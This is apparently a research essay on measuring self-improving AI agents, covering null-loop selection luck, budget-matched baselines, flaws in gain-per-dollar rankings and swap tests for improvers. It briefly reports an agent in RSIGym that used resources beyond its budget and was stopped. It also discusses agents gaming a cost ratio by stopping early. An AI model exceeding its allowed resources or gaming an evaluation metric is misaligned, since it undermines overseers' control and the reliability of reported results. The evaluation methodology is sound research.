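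Under a dollar cap, shorter prompts allow more steps. Suppose each step costs 20 cents for the prompt and 5 cents for everything else. A $5 budget then buys 20 steps. If a shorter prompt costs 2 cents, each step costs 7 cents and the same budget buys 71.

The final agent may have a better algorithm, or it may only spend less per step. FML-Bench offers some evidence, because Weco limited runs there to 100 steps instead of a dollar amount, so cheaper steps couldn't have given the final agent more of them. It still scored 4.9 points more than the original. Five of the original's 54 runs ended early because its prompt no longer fitted into the model's context, but that seems too few to explain the whole gain.

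The final agent also searches differently from the original, which always builds on its highest-scoring solution. It divides its attempts among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite. It mostly picks the strategy that looks most promising, but gives some preference to those it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it continues from the best solution so far with a different strategy. These search changes could help under a step cap as well as a dollar cap.

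Lower spending per step may matter more in the comparison with the production agent. The final agent had the higher average on all three benchmarks with dollar caps, but the two were level on FML-Bench, which had no dollar cap. The production agent's prompts were also 2.6 to 14 times longer, which fits this explanation. The benchmark results are only weak evidence for it, because FML-Bench also used different tasks and a different model. To test it, Weco would have to run both agents on the same tasks, once with a dollar cap and once with a step cap.

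The value of using fewer tokens also depends on prices. A large discount for cached input would probably favour the original agent, because its long prompts mostly repeat earlier text.

The cap also affected what the search rejected. Several proposals added ensembling, in which an agent combines the answers from several model calls. The best of three versions that used majority votes scored 0.031 below the incumbent. The outer agent repeatedly noted in its analyses that the extra calls used money that could have paid for more search steps. With a larger budget, ensembling might have been worth its cost.

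Weco checked whether the final agent's advantage holds at a larger budget. At $20 per run instead of $5, the final agent scored 1858 ± 22 on ALE-Bench with Gemini 3 Flash, while the original agent scored 1796 ± 24 with the much more expensive Claude Fable 5. On MLE-Bench with Fable 5, however, the two agents were within one standard error of each other. The larger budget also made the original agent's prompts outgrow the model's context in 48 of the ALE-Bench runs.

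### What a loop reports when nothing improves

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates what a loop would report if none of its changes helped. In the calculation, the loop scores the original agent and $N$ proposals, and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far. The calculation assumes that all versions are equally good and that their scores differ only through independent random errors from the same distribution.

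Each of the first $i$ scores is then equally likely to be the highest, so the $i$-th score sets a new record with probability $1/i$. The original agent's score comes first, which makes the expected number of accepted proposals

$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1}\frac{1}{i}$$

For 99 proposals, this is $\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2$. The last incumbent has the highest of 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, that score is on average $2.5\sigma$ above the true value. The original agent's score is correct on average, so the expected gain is $2.5\sigma$ on the loop's scores and zero on a fresh test.

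A null loop therefore has a positive cost-normalised improvement rate. If $\sigma$ is 2 points and each of the 99 tests costs $10, the loop appears to gain about 5 points per $1,000, which is roughly the figure for SICA's best SWE-bench result. Cheaper tests would raise the apparent rate.

AIDE²'s three runs accepted seven, two and four proposals, 13 in total. Three null loops would be expected to accept 12.6 if each scored 99 proposals. A single null loop has about an 11% chance of accepting seven or more, and the chance that at least one of three does so is about 30%. The runs scored fewer than 99 because faulty proposals received no grade, but this makes little difference. The expected number per run would fall from 4.2 to 3.9 if a quarter of the proposals were faulty, and to 3.5 if half were.

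The timing in the eight-day run looks less like luck. New records become rarer in a null loop because each one has to beat every earlier score. After the first 25 proposals, a null loop would accept 1.3 more on average, while AIDE² accepted five. A null loop would accept five or more about 1% of the time. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because I chose the cut-off after seeing the results and this run had the most acceptances of the three runs.

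Selection alone would explain the whole rise of 0.075 if the standard deviation of a grade were about 0.03, and about a third of it if the standard deviation were 0.01. Weco describes differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise but doesn't give a standard deviation, so the share due to selection is uncertain. Weco also acknowledges that one lucky grade can derail the search, because a falsely accepted version becomes the starting point for everything after it.

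Real loops differ from the null loop in both directions. Some proposals are worse than the original, and many of AIDE²'s scored far below the incumbent, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky record. Errors may also be correlated, since all versions attempt the same tasks. If errors were perfectly correlated, equally good versions would all get the same score and the loop would accept none of them. Chen and colleagues therefore present the null loop as a reference point, not a limit on the gain from luck.

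The held-out results are much stronger evidence that the final agent is better. Luck on the selection tasks doesn't carry over to new runs on other tasks, and a gain of seven standard errors on ALE-Bench is very unlikely to be chance. The held-out tests also avoid a problem with the selection grade. The final agent includes a patch to one selection task's scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The patch was sensible, but it could have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

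These tests show that one run produced a better agent. Weco did not run the same tests on the final agents of the other two runs, so the results support a narrower claim than the acceptance counts seem to.

### Lucky winners on a second test

Other studies have measured how much selected versions lose when retested. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, where 19 of 23 selected candidates looked better in their first evaluation than on average in later ones. Without a selection effect, about half would have. In another system, MedForge-RSI, the best result from a single run often failed to recur in repeated runs.

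Searching with a noisy test can also be worse than not searching. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared three automatic methods for designing a harness that answers questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The methods selected from dozens of harnesses using the 2024 questions, with three runs per question. The selected harnesses scored over 10 points lower on the 2025 questions.

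Part of that drop probably came from harder questions, since a simple majority vote over repeated answers also lost about 5 points. But when Gideoni and colleagues tested the selected harnesses ten times on the original questions, the harnesses scored lower there too. All three methods picked harnesses that did worse on the 2025 questions than the majority vote, which needed no search. The evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve was also no better than picking the best of 50 independently written harnesses, with a 49% chance of winning a comparison between single runs.

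### Ways to measure or reduce selection luck

The most direct check is to repeat the whole search several times and run every final agent on the same held-out tests. This shows whether the search would find a comparable agent again, but each repeat costs as much as the original search. Rerunning the original final agent with different random seeds isn't a substitute, because it measures only how much that agent's score varies.

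A null control runs the same loop with nothing useful to learn from. In the simplest version, all 99 "proposals" are identical copies of the original agent, and the highest score shows how much selection can add. Developers can estimate this with far fewer tests by testing the original perhaps 20 times, estimating $\sigma$ from the results and multiplying by 2.5. Each test needs a new run, because variation in how an agent searches is part of the noise.

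Shuffled feedback tests whether the improver benefits from accurate information about its earlier proposals. The improver still writes real proposals but receives wrong information about earlier ones. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a careful version for a model that writes software tests. The real feedback lists earlier test inputs and the faults each one detected. The placebo has the same template, number of rounds and amount of history, but assigns inputs and faults at random. In AIDE², the equivalent would be shuffling the earlier versions' grades before the outer agent reads them, while still using the correct grades for acceptance. If the final agents did just as well on held-out tasks, the outer agent would have gained nothing from knowing which versions had worked.

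Even feedback that beats a placebo may not be worth the compute it uses. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) compares giving small code models feedback with blind resampling, in which the model tries again without seeing its earlier attempt. Both methods could generate the same number of answers. Showing a model only its previous code made its results worse. Adding facts from running the code made up for that harm, but the results were no better than those of blind resampling.

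A stricter acceptance rule can prevent some false acceptances. AIDE² graded each version once, with several runs per task, and compared new versions with the incumbent's stored grade. If that grade is too high by luck, it also causes better versions to be rejected later. Retesting the incumbent alongside each promising challenger would reduce both false acceptances and false rejections.

Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of an AIME score to half a point would take more than 60 runs per question, over 20 times the usual cost. They instead recommend a cascade, which gives every candidate a cheap test and retests only the best 20%, for about half the cost of giving every candidate the larger test. Random sampling found a harness about as good as a majority vote over ten answers when it used the cascade and compared whole score distributions instead of averages.

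Retesting alone doesn't correct for the number of decisions a loop makes. If a loop tests 99 useless proposals, each with a 5% chance of being accepted by mistake, it will still accept about five. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) introduces an acceptance procedure called REUSE. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change it accepts over the entire run is a true improvement, even though the loop keeps reusing the same test set. Chen and colleagues report that the share of false acceptances in their experiments was zero with REUSE, compared with up to 20.7% with existing methods.

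Near the maximum score, validation can require even more testing than the lower bound given earlier. In the validation procedure from *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, the number of test tasks and the number of runs per task both grow roughly as $1/u^2$, where $u$ is the remaining distance to the maximum. Halving that distance quadruples both numbers. This much testing is sufficient, but a better procedure might need less.

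### The same budget for a simpler search

A budget-matched comparison, which gives a simpler method the same resources, shows whether a self-improving loop was a good use of the money, and none of the checks above does. In a census of 90 studies, Chen and colleagues found such comparisons in 37% and null controls in 19%. For AIDE², a natural comparison would be to make 99 independent rewrites of the original agent and run the best one on the held-out tests. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from building each rewrite on the previous one.

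*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that three rounds of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, take seven calls, so the fair comparison is a vote among seven independent answers. With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling beat both Self-Refine and Reflexion, a related method, when each used the same number of tokens.

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, similarly found that independent attempts gave better accuracy for their cost than agents on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. This held across all the models and difficulty levels tested. They also derive a measure for choosing between methods. For independent attempts with a reliable checker, the earlier formula for success within a dollar budget implies that the best method has the lowest $\ln(1-p)/c$,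 where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds and $c$ is its cost. A $1 attempt that succeeds 20% of the time scores −0.22, and a $4 agent that succeeds 50% of the time scores −0.17. The $1 attempt is better because, for $4, at least one of four attempts succeeds 59% of the time.

Those comparisons concern single answers. Gideoni and colleagues tested systems that evolve programs over many generations, which are closer to self-modifying agents. They compared these systems with two baselines. Random sampling generates many independent programs with a model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

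| Tasks | Same resource for each method | Compared with | Random sampling equal or better | Sequential sampling equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours and one GPU | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Programming-contest heuristics | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

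The AIDE in this table is the older agent from which AIDE²'s starting version descends. Its tree search, designed for these competitions, had little advantage over sequential sampling, a much simpler method, though this result is not evidence about the later agent.

The counts make the results look more decisive than they are. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, and several methods found practically the same bound. They also found that prompts can matter more than the search. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them. A comparison is therefore still unfair if one method gets better hints, even when spending is equal.

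Keeping the best program so far does seem to help on some problems. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) changes repeated sampling only by making every new program an edit of the best one so far. With equal numbers of model responses, this method did best on circle packing and on a problem about overlapping functions, but there was no significant difference on a third problem. Its record for circle packing beats the previous best by only about three parts in a billion, but selection luck is a much smaller concern here than with AIDE², because a computer can check exactly whether a packing is valid, even if it was found by luck.

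Beck and colleagues also tested a method that tries random changes to the model's weights and then shifts the weights towards the changes that worked. On circle packing, this raised the average score of the programs but lowered the best one. The method found better programs when the learning rate was set to zero, so that it still tried random changes but learned nothing from them. This comparison serves as a null control for weight training. Ordinary repeated sampling did better than both versions.

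Simple sampling doesn't always keep up with evolutionary search. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares methods for writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while all three evolutionary variants kept improving. The comparison equalised the number of proposals but not tokens, so the evolutionary variants may have used more tokens if their prompts were longer.

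Comparison with a fixed improver is more demanding, because the system keeps its search loop and loses only the ability to improve the improver. The frozen version of the Darwin Gödel Machine is one such comparison, but it cost less than half as much as the full system. *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026) compares its full system with a simple greedy search that had a fixed improver and a larger budget. The full system gained 2.0 percentage points more and used 19.5% fewer tokens, including those for training the improver. Training accounted for 1.3 of the 2.0 points, and a better search method for the other 0.7. The token total spreads the training over eight searches, so a user who ran only one or two might not save any tokens.

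## When gain per dollar ranks systems wrongly

Systems with equal budgets don't always spend equal amounts. Some stop early, and dividing each system's gain by its spending can then rank a system first even if it improved the least.

*RSIGym*, published in October 2026, reports enough detail to show this. In its main experiment, six AI agents each tried to improve the same fairly small open model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base), running in a minimal harness. An agent could write training data, choose the training settings and rewrite the model's harness, but it did not change itself. It did this separately for five benchmarks, with up to $500 each time for training, model calls and tests. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, AIME, GPQA Diamond and SkillsBench, which consists of science, office and finance tasks.

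### The agent with the smallest gain comes first

Each agent's score is the RSI-Index, which is based on the share of the gap to a perfect score that the agent closed. For one benchmark, this share is

$$g = \frac{s_{\text{final}} - s_{\text{start}}}{1 - s_{\text{start}}}$$

where $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{final}}$ are the target's scores, between 0 and 1, before and after the agent's work. The index is the average of $g$ over the five benchmarks. For example, Claude Opus 5 raised the SWE-bench score from 17.7% to 50.3%. That is about 33 of the 82 points available, so it closed 40% of the gap. A system that never changes gets an index of 0, and one that gets worse has a negative index.

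The table adds two ratios, calculated from the published totals for each agent's five runs.

| Agent | RSI-Index | Spending | Index per $1,000 | Hours | Index per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.481 | $1,910 | 0.25 | 44.9 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.453 | $2,084 | 0.22 | 32.0 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.434 | $1,096 | 0.40 | 39.2 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.409 | $1,343 | 0.30 | 19.3 | 2.12 |
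| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.332 | $862 | 0.39 | 17.6 | 1.89 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.208 | $162 | 1.29 | 16.0 | 1.30 |

GPT-6 Sol closed the smallest share of the gap but has by far the highest index per $1,000. The two Claude models closed the largest shares and have the lowest indexes per $1,000. Dividing by hours instead of dollars puts Astra first, but Opus 5, which gained the most, is last again.

DeepSeek gained more than Astra and spent less, and Opus 5 gained more than Opus 5.5 and spent less, so ranking these pairs doesn't require a ratio. In the other comparisons, the system that gained more also spent more, and gain per dollar weighs gain against cost in a way that few buyers would choose.

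### Stopping early

GPT-6 Sol spent only 6.5% of the $2,500 available for its five runs, while Opus 5.5 spent 83%. Nothing forced GPT-6 Sol to stop early, and on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench it submitted its work without completing a single test of it.

Almost three quarters of GPT-6 Sol's index came from AIME, where all six agents closed at least 75% of the gap. Part of that gain was probably easy to find, since the agents' AIME harnesses combine several sampled answers, much like a majority vote. On the other four benchmarks, GPT-6 Sol closed an average of 7% of the gap and Opus 5 closed 36%.

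An agent can score higher on gain per dollar by stopping early, even when continuing would improve the target further. Suppose an agent closes 20% of the gap with its first $100, another 10% with the next $150 and another 5% with the last $250. Its index per $1,000 is 2.0 if it stops after $100, 1.2 if it stops after $250 and 0.7 if it spends the full $500.

When returns diminish, so that the gain $G(C)$ starts at zero and each dollar adds less than the one before, gain per dollar, $G(C)/C$, falls as spending $C$ rises. An agent rewarded for this ratio therefore does best by stopping almost as soon as it has gained anything. The ratio rises at first only if the search has to spend a lot before its first gain, for example on a long training run.

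RSIGym itself provides some evidence of diminishing returns. In a separate run, Opus 5 improved an existing harness called DSH while the model's weights stayed fixed. The Terminal-Bench score rose from 30.3% to 40.8%, with most of the gain coming from the first rewrite. In eight of ten comparisons that used the same harness and tasks, the version with more training scored lower. These tests were small, so they indicate at most the direction of the effect.

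*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures the same tendency in agents working on a single problem. It uses Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one set has ten times as many independent attempts as another, the odds are ten to one that its best attempt beats the other's, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. At small budgets, several agents gained more than this by building on their earlier results. At the largest budgets, up to 100 million tokens, every agent gained less than this in the pooled results, and starting again would have been a better use of the next tokens.

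GPT-6 Sol may still be an unusually efficient researcher. To tell, we would need to know how much of the gap Opus 5 had closed by the time it had spent $162, but RSIGym reports only final scores. Its ratios compare the beginning of one agent's curve with the average over most of another's.

Singh and colleagues use a saturation rule that ignores spending after the score has nearly levelled off. This only partly solves the problem, because an agent that levels off early at a modest score can still get a higher rate than one that keeps improving.

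### How far to trust the RSIGym figures

The spending figures leave out the research agents' own inference, which RSIGym bills separately. This omission matters most for agents that spent little, so GPT-6 Sol's first place is less secure than its threefold lead suggests. If its inference had cost $162 over the five runs, including it would halve GPT-6 Sol's gain per dollar, while the same amount would lower Opus 5's by 8%. About $73 of inference per run would bring GPT-6 Sol down to DeepSeek's 0.40, if DeepSeek's own inference were free.

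The agents could also test their work on the benchmark tasks during development, so the final scores are not held-out. This probably raises the scores of agents that tested many versions, for the same reason that a null loop appears to make progress. GPT-6 Sol can't have benefited in this way on the two benchmarks it didn't test on, so the real difference between it and the agents that spent more may be smaller than the index shows.

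Each agent had only one run per benchmark, so luck affected every score. Opus 5 and Astra each repeated SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench with a $1,000 budget, which gives some idea of how much scores vary by chance. Three of the four scores rose, though Astra's two gains were small, at 7 of 300 attempts and 5 of 267.

In the fourth rerun, Opus 5 spent $869 on Terminal-Bench instead of $440 and scored 0.0599 lower. The share of the gap it closed fell from 18.4% to 11.7%, and its gain per $1,000 fell from 0.42 to 0.13. I doubt the larger allowance caused the drop. None of the four reruns used all of its $1,000, so the difference may mostly be variation between runs of the same agent.

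A difference of that size on one benchmark changes the RSI-Index by about 0.013. The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is 0.028, so similar luck on a few benchmarks could reverse their order. Such luck could hardly close the 0.27 gap between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol.

RSIGym's developers also stopped one monitored run and excluded it from the results because the agent had used resources outside its budget.

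### Five points at the bottom and five points at the top

Gain per dollar also depends on how gain is measured. A rise from 20% to 25% and a rise from 90% to 95% are both 5-point gains, but the first removes one-sixteenth of the errors and the second removes half.

| Measure of the gain | From 20% to 25% | From 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 5 |
| Share of the gap closed | 6% | 50% |
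| Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Nines, $-\log_{10}(1-p)$ | 0.03 | 0.30 |

If both improvements cost $1,000, they gain the same number of points per dollar, but the second has a rate eight times higher when measured by share of the gap closed and almost eleven times higher when measured in nines. The number of nines is how many times the error rate has been cut to a tenth of its previous value, starting from 100%. A system that is right 90% of the time has one nine, and one that is right 99% of the time has two.

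Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a reason to expect steady progress in nines. Suppose a task requires $T$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. If the tokens are independent, the model completes the task with probability $e^{-LT}$, so for small errors the error rate $\epsilon$ is about $LT$. Loss falls as a power of training compute $C$, roughly as $L = AC^{-\alpha}$, which gives

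$$\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} \approx \alpha\log C - \log(AT)$$

If the error rate falls as a power law in compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of nines (90% accuracy is one nine, 99% is two). Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, going from 10% errors to 5% gains 5 points and going from 5% to 2.5% gains only 2.5 points, although each step multiplies compute by about 90 and adds about 0.3 nines.

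Measuring gains in nines still rewards stopping early, though. The second halving adds as many nines as the first but takes 90 times as much additional compute, so its gain per unit of compute is 90 times lower in nines and 180 times lower in points. The derivation also concerns model training and treats tokens as independent, so it can't be used to predict what a search over harnesses will return.

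The same problem appears when scores rise with working time. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) fits curves on which a score $q$ changes with time $\tau$ according to

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial\log\tau} = \kappa\,q(1-q)$$

Two systems with the same growth coefficient $\kappa$ improve equally fast in log-odds. But a system at 50% gains almost three times as many percentage points as one at 90%, because $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. If we measured only points, the system at 90% would wrongly appear to be learning more slowly.

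When RSIGym's gains are measured in nines, GPT-6 Sol still ranks first per dollar, but GPT-6.1 Sol overtakes DeepSeek and Opus 5 overtakes Astra. The second change depends on very little data. Opus 5's target got only 4 of 180 AIME attempts wrong. With 8 wrong, Opus 5 would have stayed behind Astra, and with none wrong, its gain would have been infinite. A log scale makes small differences near a perfect score visible, but it also magnifies the effect of chance there.

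The right scale depends on how much harm a mistake does. METR notes that the last few percentage points before perfect reliability can be worth much more than the same number of points in the middle of the scale. This applies to an agent that pays invoices with nobody checking. For an agent that looks for mathematical proofs, a computer can reject the failures, so raising the success rate from 0% to 5% may be worth more than any later gain.

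Fogelson and colleagues show that this choice also affects predictions about who will lead. If a score has a maximum, a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially, because hardware and methods improve for both and neither can pass the maximum. On an unbounded measure such as nines, the bigger spender can keep its lead forever. An engineer who wants correct answers on tasks of a fixed length will eventually see little difference between the cheap system and the expensive one, but an engineer who wants the longest task an agent can do with an acceptable error rate will continue to see a difference.

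### What a low cap can hide

A test with a tight cap on each task may not detect a new generation's advantage if that advantage lies in harder tasks that take longer, even though such a cap seems a natural way to encourage efficiency.

Suppose two generations attempt the same 100 tasks. Both can solve 50 easy tasks using 500,000 tokens per task. The newer one can also solve 20 hard tasks using 5 million tokens per task. Every failed attempt runs until it reaches the cap.

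| | Cap of 1 million tokens | Cap of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older generation | 50 solved, 75M tokens | 50 solved, 525M tokens |
| Newer generation | 50 solved, 75M tokens | 70 solved, 425M tokens |

The two generations are indistinguishable under the lower cap, but under the higher cap the newer one solves 20 more tasks than the older one and uses fewer tokens, because it has fewer failures that run to the limit. Raising the cap also lowers the newer generation's tasks solved per million tokens from 0.67 to 0.16. Choosing the cap with the better ratio would therefore hide the improvement, and testing a self-modifying system under that cap would give no reason to keep the newer version.

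*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) looked for this effect in real models. Its main experiment compared three generations each of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six models used the same harness on five benchmarks, with five runs per task under each of two feedback conditions. Each run allowed repeated submissions and had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens.

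The value of a larger budget varied greatly by benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, rose 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the usual maximum of 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The FrontierMath result comes from just 12 problems and differed a lot between models. However, the two oldest models levelled off earlier there, while the later ones generally kept improving, so a 1-million-token cap would have understated the newer models' performance more.

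McFadyen and colleagues then divide the difference between generations into three parts, adding data from a set of hacking exercises. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Reliability is how often it solves a task within its reach, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to do so. Newer models had greater reach on all six test sets, higher reliability on five and better efficiency on four. They conclude that the gains came mainly from reach and reliability. Efficiency did not improve significantly on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the two test sets where larger budgets helped most in the main experiment.

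A measure based only on the cost of tasks that both generations can solve would miss the gains in reach. But in some fields, efficiency improves along with reach. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) tested successive OpenAI models in the same coding harness on questions about databases. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 needed far fewer turns per question than o3, which helped make it more than twice as token-efficient. It also scored over 35 points higher, so any sensible ratio would rank the two correctly.

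Both studies compare models, so their results may not carry over to a system that keeps its model and rewrites its harness. For such systems, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a low cap can allow the system to get worse, as well as hide progress. Even if a loop accepts only changes that raise the score under a time limit, the score without a limit can fall. Suppose the original version solves 20 tasks, all too slowly to count under the limit. Each accepted rewrite lets the system solve one new task within the limit but leaves it unable to solve two of the slow ones. After ten rewrites, the score under the limit has risen from 0 to 10, while the score without a limit has fallen from 20 to 10.

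The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often. It suggests the inexpensive practice of using a fixed budget in each round for speed and occasionally retesting with a larger one.

### When a buyer should use the ratio

Cost still matters. Buyers and laboratories have budgets, and a score without a spending cap favours whoever spends the most. Erol and colleagues argue that AI systems will spread through the economy only if the value they produce exceeds what they cost to run. Higher spending often buys no improvement. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* compares two agents on a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 got 40% right for $1,577, while SeeAct with GPT-5 Medium got 42% right for $171. A leaderboard without costs would show these as nearly equal. Gundlach and colleagues found that rising scores over time can also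 reflect the use of more expensive models.

A low cost does not guarantee a high gain per dollar either. *InferenceBench* (2026) tests agents on making a language model run faster on a given processor. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the cheaper agents at $81.88, but it sped the model up so little that *InferenceBench* warns against reading its low cost as good value.

Gain per dollar is the right criterion when gains can be added together. Suppose a laboratory has $2,500 and 15 different small models to improve. At RSIGym's prices, GPT-6 Sol could work on all 15 for about $2,430 and close about 21% of the gap for each, if it did as well with the others. Opus 5 could finish only one, closing 48% of its gap, so GPT-6 Sol is the better choice.

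With only one model to improve, the laboratory can't multiply GPT-6 Sol's gain by 15, because repeated runs would mostly find the same easy improvements and the total gain can't exceed the whole gap. The relevant measure is then the price of the additional gain. DeepSeek cost $934 more than GPT-6 Sol and closed another 22.6 percentage points of the gap, at about $41 per point. Opus 5 cost $815 more than DeepSeek and closed another 4.7 points, at about $175 per point.

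If a point is worth less than $8, none of the six agents is worth using. GPT-6 Sol is the best choice between $8 and $41, DeepSeek between $41 and $175, and Opus 5 above that. The exact limits would change if the missing inference costs were included or the agents were run again. But three of the six agents could each be the right choice depending on how much a point is worth, which a single ratio doesn't show.

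### What to publish beside the ratio

The best remedy is to publish the whole curve of gain against spending. Ren and colleagues similarly recommend tracking a self-improving agent's performance from one iteration to the next under a cumulative budget. For testing, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide shared range. Both practices are needed because score curves can cross, so a gain at one evaluation budget may be a loss at another.

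If full curves are too expensive, measuring performance at a few budgets is enough to expose most reversals. In RSIGym, each agent could submit its best system so far after spending $30, $100, $250 and $500. If an agent stopped early, its last submission would also count at the later budgets. Readers could then compare GPT-6 Sol with Opus 5 at the amount GPT-6 Sol actually spent, and see whether Opus 5's advantage appeared only later. RSIGym's services already itemise costs and record the results of every development test, so its developers could draw rough curves from existing runs. Reliable curves would need held-out tasks and several runs per agent.

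Any ratio should appear next to the starting score, the final score and the total cost, including the agent's own inference. Readers can then calculate the gain on another scale or estimate the cost of the next increment. They can also see where the ratio fails, such as when it is negative, which can mean that a system became either better and cheaper or worse and more expensive. The entry for GPT-6 Sol would show that the index rose from 0 to 0.208, that $162 of the allowed $2,500 was spent, not including the research agent's inference, and that the ratio was 1.29 per $1,000.

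## Testing whether a later generation is better at improving

A curve of gain against spending shows how much a system improved, but not whether it became better at making improvements. Developers of self-modifying systems often claim that theirs did. The claim matters because a system that keeps getting better at improving itself might need less spending for each new gain than for the last.

### What the history of one run leaves open

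In a self-modifying system, the improver changes along with the system it works on. A later improver therefore works on a different system from the first improver, and that system may be easier or harder to improve. If the later improver makes a larger gain, the reason could be that it is better at improving or that its system was easier to improve.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two systems, A and B, which both score zero. On average, any improver adds 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If researchers see an earlier improver work only on A and a later one only on B, the later one will tend to look better, even though both would do equally well on average on the same system.

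| | Gain on system A | Gain on system B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 (seen) | 0.8 (never seen) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (never seen) | 0.8 (seen) |

The later improver appears eight times as good, although the two improvers would do equally well on either system. Comparing only systems with equal scores doesn't correct this, because systems A and B both score zero.

The comparison can also make a better improver look worse. Suppose that, on the same budget, the original improver closes 25% of the gap to a perfect score and a later one closes 40%. The original gains 15 points from a score of 40%, while the later one gains only 8 points from a score of 80%. The later one's rate per dollar therefore looks lower, although it is the better improver.

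More runs of the same kind may not help either. Chen and colleagues prove that if a system's state fully determines its improver, any results from such runs can also be explained by assuming the improver has no effect. Random changes weaken this dependence in practice, because two runs can reach similar systems with different improvers. But when a loop edits its improver only through its own accepted changes, the system's state comes close to fully determining the improver.

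An agent's task score is a poor substitute for a direct test of its ability to self-improve, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments found by comparing agents' scores with those of their descendants.

### Same start, same budget

A swap test supplies the missing entries in the table. It has five steps:

1. Save the earlier and the later improver, and keep both unchanged during the test.
2. Give each improver an identical copy of one starting system.
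3. Give both the same improvement budget, covering proposals, rejected candidates and tests, and give every candidate the same evaluation budget.
4. Choose each improver's final system by a rule fixed in advance, and score it on held-out tasks.
5. Repeat the whole search several times with each improver, and compare the two sets of final scores.

Both improvers spend the same amount on the same system, so the ratio of their improvement rates equals the ratio of their gains. If the earlier improver adds 5 points for $1,000 and the later one adds 7, the later one's rate is 40% higher on that system.

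The second step is stricter than it looks because improvers can carry over useful material. Chen and colleagues' census includes a study of a system called SwarmRSI, in which the later improver carried over research notes that included parts of solutions. Those parts could produce a gain on new tasks even if the improver had learned nothing about how to improve a system.

A swap test also shows which improver is better only for the starting systems it uses. An improver that has learned to repair broken agents may not improve good ones. Researchers can test both improvers on the original system and the latest one, which fills in all four cells of the table. Alternatively, they can average the results over a larger set of starting systems that they choose in advance.

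### A changing improver against a frozen one

Many studies instead run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver frozen. The Darwin Gödel Machine included such a comparison, but the run with a frozen improver cost less than the full system's run. With equal budgets, a developer could use such a comparison to judge whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a run of that length.

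Comparing a run whose improver changes with a run that keeps the original improver doesn't show that the last improver is better than the first, because the two runs soon work on different systems. The changing improver might have made one lucky early edit that led to a system with many easy improvements left. The original improver might have found those improvements just as well starting from the same system.

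A swap test leaves out what the later improver cost to produce. Suppose the earlier improver gains 5 points per $1,000 search and the later one gains 7, but the later one cost $5,000 to produce. If both work on many separate systems, so that gains add up, the earlier improver could have gained 25 points with that $5,000. The later improver gains two extra points per search, so it needs 13 searches to catch up. Someone deciding whether to pay for better improvers needs to compare them both with and without the production cost.

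### MetaRSI's forked system

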